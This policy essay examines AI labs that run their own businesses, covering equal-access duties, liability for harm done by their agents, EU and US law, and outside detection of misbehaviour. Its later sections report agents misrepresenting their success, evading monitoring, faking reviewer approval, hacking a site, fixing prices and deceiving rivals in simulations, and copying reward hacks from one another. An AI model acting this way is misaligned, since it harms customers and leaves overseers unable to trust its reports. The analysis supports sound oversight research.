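Besanson's "Neutral Inference" proposal would require a lab to give competitors nearly the same quality of service as its own products, keep records of how its assistants choose between services, offer fair terms without punishing customers who also use other labs, and justify keeping a model from some customers. These duties would apply only if customers depended heavily on the lab and found it hard to switch, the lab competed with them in several product categories, and regulators had already found discrimination. In April 2026, Besanson thought that Google and OpenAI met these conditions and that regulators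 should watch Anthropic's coding business.

A lab with one drug company might escape these duties because it competed with its customers in only one industry. Even if the duties applied, they would take effect only after the lab had first discriminated, by which time it might already have a patent. Besanson would also allow a small gap in quality, and suggests that 10–15% is reasonable. A gap that size may not matter much for a chatbot, but if the lab's search for an antibody took 90 days and a competitor's took 100, the lab could file its patent first every time.

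### When safety keeps the best model off the market

Ramzanali and Rajan intend to allow restrictions that prevent misuse. But as drafted, their exception only frees labs from any duty to guard against malicious activity, when it presumably should let them refuse access to prevent it. The lab in the earlier example, which keeps a dangerous biology model from drugmakers but lets its own drug researchers use it, would therefore have to argue that its refusal was reasonable.

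Besanson's conditions for restricting a model work best when a lab has already given some outsiders access. If it has given none access, a regulator could still ask why drugmakers can't use the model under the same safeguards as the lab's own researchers.

The lab's one good argument against equal access would be that every additional user adds risk. Suppose each organisation with access, including the lab, has a 1% chance each year of leaking the model or letting someone misuse it. If the lab admits 29 drugmakers and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one such incident rises from 1% to 26%. Equal access could therefore be a mistake even if every drugmaker is as careful as the lab.

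The lab could reduce the risk by having drugmakers' scientists work on the lab's secured computers. It would then need a strict information barrier, because the scientists would be revealing their most valuable ideas on a competitor's premises. Or the lab's own drug researchers could wait to use the model until it was safe enough to sell. That would be fair to competitors, but patients might get treatments later. An exception for diseases that no customer is working on would avoid much of this delay without putting any competitor at a disadvantage.

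### When computing power runs short

Equal prices don't guarantee equal treatment when computing power is scarce. A high price makes outside drugmakers use less, but it restrains a lab's own drug company less because that company is paying its parent.

A regulator could tell the lab to cut every request by the same proportion. Suppose the lab has 100 units of computing power, outside drugmakers want 90 and its own company wants 30. The outsiders would get 75 and the lab's company 25. But the lab could cheat by having its company ask for 60. The outsiders would then get 60 and the lab's company 40, which is more than it needs. Dividing the supply according to past use would prevent this, but would leave a new drugmaker with nothing.

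The Vanderbilt draft bars a lab from favouring its affiliates when computing power is scarce, but doesn't explain how the lab should divide that power. An auction might work if the lab's drug company were a separate subsidiary with outside shareholders, who would lose money if the subsidiary overpaid. The FCC's 1971 rule was simpler and stricter. It barred telephone companies from using even their spare computers to compete with their customers.

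### When there is no customer to compare with

A lab's drug company might use the model in ways that no customer has bought, such as running 10,000 agents for a month or retraining the model on its own experiments. A regulator would then have no similar customer whose treatment it could compare with the drug company's.

The solution Computer III suggests is to define what the supplier must offer before anyone asks for it. A lab's drug company could be required to order everything through the same API as outsiders, at published prices. Competitors could then buy the same service, even if none had done so yet. But the lab's engineers could no longer quickly adapt a model for their colleagues in drug research. Anthropic develops drugs partly to learn how to improve its tools, and this rule would slow that down.

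None of the three proposals would apply to a lab that sells no models. There is also less reason to regulate such a lab, because it has no customers to cut off and no access to anyone else's requests.

A lab could try to escape the rules and keep its customers by splitting itself up. A holding company could own one company that sells a general model and another that trains a biology model only for the group's drug business. The Vanderbilt draft would cover the seller and the holding company, but it may not cover the company that trains the biology model. Railroads and coal companies under common ownership had a similar arrangement until the Supreme Court ended it in 1920.

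## Who answers for harm done by a lab's own agents

Rules on equal treatment protect companies that buy from a lab, but not people harmed by the lab's agents. Suppose a driver asks her insurer's claims agent whether her damaged car is safe to drive. The agent wrongly says it is, the brakes fail, and she breaks her leg.

A company is accountable for a person's injury if that person, or an authority acting for them, can identify the company, make it explain what happened, and make it pay or stop. The table compares an insurer that buys model access with one that a lab runs itself.

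| | The lab sells model access to an insurer | The lab runs the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The policy names the insurer, but the driver may not know which lab made the model | The policy names the lab's insurer, and the lab also made the model |
| Explain | The insurer has the file and the agent's instructions, and the lab knows how it trained the model | The lab has everything, and nobody else has a copy |
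| Pay or stop | The driver can sue the insurer, and either company can shut the agent down | The driver can sue the lab's insurer, which may have little money, and only the lab can shut the agent down without a court or regulator |

### One company to blame

When a lab and an insurer share the work, each can blame the other. The insurer might argue that the model misread the driver's photographs, and the lab might reply that the insurer should have told the agent to refer such questions to a mechanic. If the lab runs the insurer, the driver doesn't need to find out which part of the company made the mistake.

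Selling access also lets a lab leave most of a loss with its customer. Software suppliers often cap what they owe a customer at about a year's fees, and a small insurer has little power to negotiate. Suppose an insurer pays a lab $1 million a year for an agent, and the agent pays out on 1,000 staged accidents at $15,000 each. Under that cap, the lab owes at most $1 million of the $15 million loss. If fixing the model would cost $3 million, the lab has little reason to do it for this customer alone. A lab that owned the insurer would lose the whole $15 million, so it would fix the model.

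This argument works only for errors that cost the company money. If the agents wrongly deny 1,000 honest claims of $15,000, and only one policyholder in ten objects and gets paid, the insurer keeps $13.5 million. An independent insurer has the same incentive, but the lab that trains its model gets none of that money. If the lab owns the insurer, the engineers who could correct the error work for the company that profits from it.

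### The airline and its chatbot

At least one company has tried to avoid responsibility for its own software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

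In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees and interest.

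The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in a piece titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

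The tribunal ruled against Air Canada even though the airline gave it no information about the nature of its chatbot. A customer can therefore hold a company to what its chatbot says without knowing who made the chatbot. This weakens the case for integration a little, since the driver could probably win against an independent insurer too. Integration matters more after the claim is decided, when someone has to bear the loss and fix the model.

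### Why agents are not employees in law

If a human claims adjuster had carelessly told the driver that her car was safe, the insurer would normally have to pay, even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the adjuster well. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and the usual test is whether the employer controls how they do the work, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

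Vicarious liability is a form of secondary liability that makes one person, such as an employer, liable for another's wrong. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines it in terms of "the actions of another person". An AI agent is not a person in law and has no legal duties to break. It therefore commits no wrong for which a lab could be vicariously liable, even though the lab controls it more closely than any employer controls its staff.

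Without vicarious liability, the driver would have to show that the company itself was careless. Moffatt won on this basis, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A lab that had tested its agent thoroughly might escape liability for a rare mistake, whereas an insurer that trained its human adjusters just as carefully would still have to pay for an adjuster's carelessness.

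Lawmakers or courts could close this gap in several ways. American agency law already makes a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" a human agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A lab running its own business does all three, so it couldn't argue that someone else was responsible for a mistake in training.

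The legal scholar Lior goes further and proposes strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Lior accepts that a developer and a deployer could both be principals and share liability. A lab that runs its own business is both developer and deployer, so a court wouldn't have to divide the damages. However, strict liability would be harsher than the rule for human staff, because an employer usually doesn't pay for an employee's reasonable mistake. One compromise would make the company pay whenever a human employee who did the same thing would have been negligent.

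The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can mostly deal with AI harms, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce's final statement expanded on non-delegable duties, which a company keeps even when someone else does the work. A hospital, for example, can remain responsible for a patient's treatment when a contractor provides it. If courts applied the same idea to agents, a patient at a lab-run clinic wouldn't need to find a human employee who had done wrong.

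### What disappears with the client

Travelers loses money if the claims assistant it built on OpenAI's model makes mistakes, so it has its own reason to test the assistant. It also has claims staff who can judge whether a decision is sensible. A lab-run insurer can hire such staff, but they would work for the company that made the model.

Suppose a lab's tests catch 90% of an agent's dangerous flaws, and a client's tests catch half of the rest. Then 5% of the flaws reach the public, compared with 10% if there is no client. The client catches fewer flaws if it runs the same tests as the lab, and none if it trusts the lab and doesn't test. But a client can also compare several labs' models, complain in public and switch to another lab.

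A lab that runs the business also has to decide whether its own product is safe enough to keep using. If the claims agent starts giving odd answers about brakes, a lab that only sells model access loses some fees by pausing it, while a lab that owns the insurer might have to stop handling claims. The lab could hire an outside auditor to do some of the checks an outside client would make, but it would choose and pay the auditor itself.

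### A subsidiary that can't pay

A lab can put its business into a separate company, and the owner of a company normally isn't responsible for its debts. Suppose a lab's subsidiary is worth $10 million and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. But the lab can lose only its $10 million subsidiary, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year.

Now suppose that a precaution costing $300,000 a year would remove the risk. It is worth taking, because it prevents $500,000 of expected harm. But it would save the lab only $100,000, so the lab has no financial reason to take it. If the accident happens, the victims recover at most 20 cents of every dollar they lost. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". A liability cap in a software contract has much the same effect on a lab that sells access, except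 that the customer bears the loss.

An accident could also damage the lab's reputation and reduce sales of its model. If the lab would lose more than $20 million in sales, on top of the subsidiary's value, the precaution pays for itself. For a lab with billions of dollars in revenue, a loss that large seems quite likely after a well-publicised accident, though less likely if the subsidiary has a different name and few people know who owns it.

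Lawmakers could require the subsidiary to hold more capital. With $30 million at stake, the lab's expected loss would equal the cost of the precaution, and with any more than that, the precaution would be worthwhile. Full compensation for an accident would still take $50 million. A regulator would have to estimate the largest plausible loss, which is difficult for a new kind of business. The rule would also affect companies unevenly, because $30 million is trivial for a lab valued at $900 billion but could keep a start-up out of the industry.

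Compulsory insurance is the other obvious remedy. The subsidiary wouldn't buy $50 million of cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be about $500,000 and the cover would save its owner only $100,000. If the law required the cover, an insurer could charge $500,000 if the lab skipped the precaution and much less if it took it. The lab would then take the precaution to save on the premium.

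This works only if the insurer can check whether the lab has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the lab again has no financial reason to spend the $300,000. To check, the insurer would need access to the lab's test results and its agents' records. A model that is a few months old also has little accident history. And because many copies of an agent can make the same mistake on the same day, the claims might all arrive together, whereas insurers usually depend on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time.

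Insurers and banks must hold capital that reflects their risks, so a lab couldn't run a large insurer through a nearly empty company. Software firms and shops generally face no such rule. Subsidiaries with little capital are therefore a bigger concern in some of the industries a lab can enter most easily.

### Two sets of duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides most responsibility between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, so a lab can still have a provider's duties even if it never sells its agent.

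The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* requires a provider to have a quality management system, keep technical documents and the logs it controls, put the system through a conformity assessment before use, and correct problems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, give competent people the authority to oversee the system, and keep logs for at least six months. If the deployer finds a serious incident, it must tell the provider and the authorities. If it believes the system may be dangerous, it must also stop using it.

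Suppose a life insurer wants an agent to set its prices, which is a high-risk use. If the insurer builds the agent on a lab's model, it is both the provider and the deployer of the agent, and the lab has separate duties as provider of the model. If the insurer buys a finished pricing agent from the lab, the lab is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The insurer can still become the provider by putting its own name on the agent or substantially modifying it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*.

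If the lab runs the life insurer, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. This makes the responsible party easy to identify, but the deployer's duty to warn the provider now only requires one department of the lab to notify another. The lab must still report serious incidents to the authorities, though they may struggle to tell when it has failed to do so.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in use on those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. Since labs replace their models every few months, that exemption may not last long.

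The list of high-risk uses has large gaps. It includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling car insurance claims, so these duties wouldn't protect the driver with the broken leg. It does cover agents that recruit staff, as Mona did at the café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, which legally employs the baristas, would have to tell workers about such a system before using it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also changed who supervises integrated companies. If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office is usually the only supervisor under the Act. It also supervises the group's own use of the system. Exceptions cover regulated products and many systems at financial institutions, so a financial supervisor would normally still supervise a lab-run life insurer's pricing agent.

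The AI Office can demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, inspect offices in the EU, and impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is up to about $6 million a day for a lab with revenue of $44 billion a year. One supervisor that sees both the model and the business could understand an accident better than two that each see only one of them. But if the AI Office is slow or short of staff, a national authority can't take over. It can only ask the AI Office to act, and may have to wait four months to hear whether it will.

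### Defective software

The driver might get compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), though not under the AI Act by itself. The directive covers products that companies sell or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive partly fills the gap that vicarious liability leaves.

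A company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the Directive can cover a lab that never sells its agent. Once the driver has made a plausible case, a court can order the lab to disclose relevant evidence. If the lab refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective, unless the lab can prove otherwise. The driver doesn't have to explain how the model works. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that one was likely. The lab can't use its contract with her to exclude or cap this liability.

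Her claim could still fail, because the Directive doesn't cover services as such or treat information as a product. The lab could argue that its insurer provided a service and that the agent only gave her wrong information. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its advice about a horseradish remedy had injured a reader. The driver could reply that the agent is software and was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A hospital patient would have a better case if an agent controlled a drug pump and gave the wrong dose.

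The lab might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries can limit this defence. According to the Directive's introduction, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile that liability with the defence.

For injuries, the Directive also makes it harder for a lab to avoid paying by operating through a subsidiary with little money. If the lab's model is a defective component of the subsidiary's agent, the victim can sue the lab for the full amount as the maker of the component. The same rule lets someone injured by an independent insurer's agent sue both the insurer and the lab, so integration may leave the victim with one fewer company to claim from. If none of the liable companies can pay, countries may set up compensation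 schemes, preferably not funded with public money.

The Directive covers only death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If a lab-run insurer's agent refuses a policyholder's honest claim, she has lost only money, so she would have to rely on her contract or insurance law. Such an insurer would probably face far more of these disputes than claims that it caused physical injuries.

### A person with a licence to lose

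In medicine, finance and law, regulators usually want a qualified person or licensed firm to take responsibility, whoever or whatever does the work. An agent can't hold a licence, so a lab has to employ licensed people or work with a licensed firm.

A drug company in the EU must have a "qualified person" who certifies each batch of medicine before sale. If Anthropic ever sold Mithril's antibody there, a qualified person would have to certify each batch, even if agents had designed the drug and scheduled its production. Doctors similarly remain responsible for the prescriptions they sign. The UK taskforce's draft statement also considered when professionals might be liable for failing to use AI, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

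British banks and insurers must name senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A lab that ran a British insurer would therefore have to put a person in charge of claims, and that person could not easily defend a breach by saying that an agent made the decision. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that British policymakers are now asking how existing rules will work as AI moves from assisting with decisions to making them.

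Courts have already punished lawyers for relying on AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the citations when the court questioned them. Arizona and England let nonlawyers own law firms but require those firms to appoint a lawyer who is responsible for compliance, so a lab that bought such a firm would have to appoint one too.

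Licensing partly makes up for a lab having no client to check its work. A doctor or lawyer at a lab-run business has a reason to refuse to sign off on work, because they have a career to protect that doesn't depend entirely on the lab. A regulator can also stop the business by suspending its licence, without anyone having to prove what went wrong inside the model.

But a signature means little if the signer has no time to check the work. A doctor who approves 1,000 agent-written prescriptions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. The lab would save a lot on doctors, and the doctor would take the blame for mistakes nobody could have caught at that speed. Regulators could limit how many decisions one person may approve in a day. A lab-run clinic would then have to hire more doctors as it grew, however many agents it had.

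## Whether outsiders can see a lab's agents misbehave

Nobody can sue a lab, or suspend its licence, over something they don't know its agents did.

Misaligned behaviour is when an agent acts against what its developer or principal intended, such as by deceiving people or faking results. It differs from error, where an agent tries to do its job and fails. For example, the café agent Mona made an error when it ordered eggs for a café with no stove, but it was misaligned when it used a second employee's name after Andon Labs had told it to stop. If Andon Labs had asked it to use false names, the misconduct would have been the owner's.

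Outsiders who see an agent misbehave will find it hard to tell why. A driver who gets a false reason for a refused insurance claim can't know whether the agent misread the policy, invented the reason to close the file, or followed an instruction to refuse more claims. Only the agent's instructions and records would show which. The cause matters because a model that invents reasons will probably do so in other businesses too, while a bad instruction affects only the business that wrote it.

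In a lab-run business, the developer and the principal are the same company, but its staff may disagree about an agent's behavior. If the lab tells an agent only to make a profit and the agent lies to a supplier, the staff who trained the model may be unhappy while the staff who run the business are pleased. It makes sense to call the lie misaligned if it breaks the lab's general rules for its models.

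### How outsiders find out now

| Source of information | What outsiders can learn from it | If the lab keeps the model and runs the business |
|---|---|---|
| Client firms | How agents behave over thousands of tasks | Closes |
| Independent researchers | How the model behaves in tests they design | Closes, unless the lab gives them access |
| Release documents | The lab's own test results | Mostly closes, because the lab releases nothing |
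| Incident reports | Serious accidents, usually in confidence | Stays open for incidents the law covers |
| Whistleblowers | What managers knew | Stays open, but with fewer employees |
| Courts | Internal records about a dispute | Stays open, if someone knows enough to sue |
| Final customers, suppliers and staff | Their own dealings with the agents | Stays open |

Outsiders have learned a lot about misbehavior from agents sold to the public. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Researchers could hardly have collected these sessions if labs had used their coding agents only internally.

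Outside tests can also add to what a lab publishes about a new model. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Five days later, according to TechFeed, a news story reported that the same model had colluded with competitors in a business simulation. Both findings could be right, since they come from different tests. Without outside access to the model, the public would have had only Anthropic's finding.

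Even if a lab doesn't release its model, people still deal with its agents. Mona's suppliers received its "EMERGENCY" emails, and its baristas talked to reporters. Agents that a lab uses only internally can also affect outsiders. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* mentions an internal OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

Whistleblowing is less likely at a company staffed mostly by AI agents because fewer people are there to report wrongdoing. If each employee independently has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting serious wrongdoing, the chance of at least one report that year is 99.3% at a company with 1,000 employees and about 5% at a company with ten.

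A lab can also run a business on a model it sells, as Anthropic does in drug research. Outside researchers can then test the model, but usually without the lab's instructions, tools and shared records, all of which can change its behaviour a great deal.

### Five hundred clients and one monitor

Suppose 500 client firms use a lab's model, and each has an independent 1% chance per month of noticing and reporting a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them does so is

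1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

Now suppose the lab keeps the model to itself and relies on one internal monitor that has a 50% chance of catching a fault. The lab then decides whether to publish what it found. A lab that sells access can run the same monitor, as far as its contracts allow, and its clients can catch faults too.

The 99.3% figure depends almost entirely on assuming that clients report faults independently. Clients of one lab use the same model, often run similar tests, and may all miss the same faults. In the table, each client has, on average, a 1% chance of reporting a fault, but some faults are easier to see than others.

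| How visible faults are | Chance that at least one of 500 clients reports a fault |
|---|---|
| Each client has a 1% chance of reporting any fault | 99.3% |
| Each client has a 2% chance with half of all faults, and none with the rest | 50% |
| Each client has a 10% chance with a tenth of all faults, and none with the rest | 10% |

If half the faults are invisible to clients, 500 clients are no better than the monitor at detecting misbehavior. Waiting another month doesn't help, and adding more clients doesn't help much. A few clients that check the work in different ways, such as a hospital, a bank and a university, would be more useful.

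The example also leaves out false alarms. If each client has a 1% chance per month of reporting a fault that doesn't exist, there will be at least one false report almost every month. For example, when developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell what had caused the complaints. Clients may also report faults to the lab privately so that their own customers don't hear about them.

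A lab-run insurer has no client firms, but it may have 100,000 policyholders. If each had an independent 0.01% chance per month of noticing a fault and complaining in public, at least one would almost certainly do so. But a policyholder sees only one claim. If the agents invented low prices for spare parts and so cut a typical $5,000 repair estimate by 3%, a driver would be unlikely to notice the missing $150. A client firm with 10,000 claims could notice, because even if claims typically vary by $5,000, a $150 fall in the average is three standard errors.

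That firm might still say nothing, because it saves $150 on every claim. Client firms are most useful for exposing misbehaviour that costs them money or could get them into trouble with their own regulator.

### What the lab can see

A lab is arguably the best judge of its own agents. When it runs the business itself, it can keep complete logs, including the instructions, messages and payments that a client would hold. If it finds a fault, it can retrain the model instead of waiting for a supplier. It also bears the losses when its agents pay fraudulent claims or fake an experiment.

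OpenAI's account of its own coding agents, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, lends some support to this argument. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed tens of millions of interactions. No client firm could review so much of a lab's work. The monitor flagged actions that departed from what the user intended or broke company policy, and people then looked at the cases that seemed problematic.

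A reader commenting on the account said the monitor caught everything that employees had reported on their own, plus other misbehaviour, but thought employees' reports were a low bar for judging it. The reader also said OpenAI grouped behaviours by how often they occurred, with categories such as "rare" and "never". According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real use. OpenAI's rates are therefore better read as minimums.

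Even if only one interaction in 10,000 is seriously wrong, 50 million interactions contain 5,000 such cases. At the 2% rate from the study of coding sessions, a business that ran 10,000 sessions a day would have about 200 in which an agent seriously misrepresented its success. But the study covered real coding work, not claims handling, so the rate for an insurer could be much higher or lower.

Labs sometimes publish unflattering findings about their own agents. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that Claudius had invented a conversation. But the shop was a small experiment, so the disclosure did Anthropic little harm. A lab running an insurer with a million customers and several lawsuits would find it harder to publish a similar finding.

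A lab has good reason to look for misbehaviour that loses it money, but much less reason to look for the kind that raises its profit.

### Agents that fix prices

Price-fixing is a good test because it can raise a business's profit while hurting its customers. If a bottle of water costs a vending business $1, and raising the price from $2 to $3 cuts sales from 100 bottles to 80, profit rises from $100 to $160. The higher price raises profit only if nearby competitors charge it too.

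Andon Labs tests how agents handle this temptation in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of its vending simulation. Rival agents can email, trade with and pay each other. In an early round with Claude Opus 4.6, the price of water rose to $3. Futurism reported that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their competitors were AI, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Vending Times reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times reported that Opus 5 won with $11,182, but that was its average in the version without rivals. Breaking the agreement probably helped the simulated customers, though GPT-5.6 Sol had deceived its rivals.

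Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, Fable 5 would lead by at least this much about one time in 20. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

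The models knew they were in simulations, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. They had also been clearly told to make money and had little reason to fear punishment. An agent that understood that a real competition authority could fine its owner might behave better. Still, the results show that models from more than one lab will try to fix prices when they can email a competitor.

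Outsiders would have trouble spotting a cartel like this in a real business. Customers would see several machines charging $3, which could also happen if water had become more expensive. Competitors in the cartel gain from it, so they have little reason to complain, although US authorities offer immunity to the first member that confesses. The clearest evidence would be the emails, which are held by the companies themselves.

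Suppose price-fixing adds $1 million a year to a lab's profit, and exposure would cost it $20 million in fines and lost sales. If the chance of exposure is 3% a year, the expected cost is $600,000 a year, so the lab has no financial reason to stop. It would have a financial reason only if the chance were above 5%. A lab might also never program its monitor to look for price-fixing.

The law changes this calculation somewhat. If managers learn about a cartel and let it continue, the company has chosen it, and it is no longer just misaligned behaviour by an agent. The complete logs that make a lab the best judge of its agents could then also be a prosecutor's best evidence against it, but only after someone outside has become suspicious enough to investigate.

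### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a workforce also share records, so one agent's misbehaviour can influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the bad test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

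When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. A separate experiment showed that most of this increase came from telling agents, in one sentence, that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team file but not the sentence.

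Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a lot. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid cites another study in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

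Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test, which may be why some used it.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in the file and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

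Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

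All the tasks involved programming, most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so it is too early to say that claims agents would copy each other in the same way. But businesses also mark work as accepted, for example by closing a file or completing a sale. If one claims agent closes files without looking at the photographs, and the shared record shows those files as finished, other agents might learn to skip the photographs too.

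Having separate client firms partly protects against this, because a cheat in one insurer's records doesn't normally reach another insurer's agents. A lab that runs one large insurer with one shared memory lacks that protection. Vaid's results also make outside tests less useful. A researcher who buys access to the model and tests one agent at a time might see 7% cheating, while the lab's teams of agents cheat far more. To learn how the business's agents behave, the researcher would need to test agents that can see each other's accepted work.

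### What labs must disclose

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large labs to assess the risks of using their models internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can read a lab's general plan for managing these risks, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

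The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with certain weapons, escaped control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or committed murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretences.

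Suppose a lab-run insurer's agents cheat 200,000 drivers out of $500 each. The total is $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. Even if the agents cheated more than two million drivers and passed the threshold, the lab could argue that these were millions of small incidents rather than one large one. Price-fixing isn't on the list of crimes.

Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Deception counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition doesn't cover an agent that lies to a policyholder or a supplier, or one that hides from a job applicant that it is an AI, as Andon Labs' shop manager did.

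A lab that deploys a new model must publish a report on the model's risks unless only the lab's own staff use it. If the lab gives the model to an insurer it owns, the insurer might count as a third party, but the law is unclear on this.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A manager who supervises the claims agents probably isn't one of them, but an older state law protects employees in general who report legal violations to the authorities. The manager could still report illegal price-fixing under that law, though it is less useful for reporting deceit that may not be illegal.

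New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the act leaves out the same kinds of deceit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that labs will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and that the law has no whistleblower protections of its own. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

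New York's version could help with lab-run businesses in two ways. Large labs must tell the state all the names under which they do business, which could reveal an insurer that doesn't use its parent's name, though it is less clear whether this includes separate subsidiaries. The law also puts its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers. An official who hears about a faulty model could ask colleagues who supervise insurers whether policyholders have been complaining.

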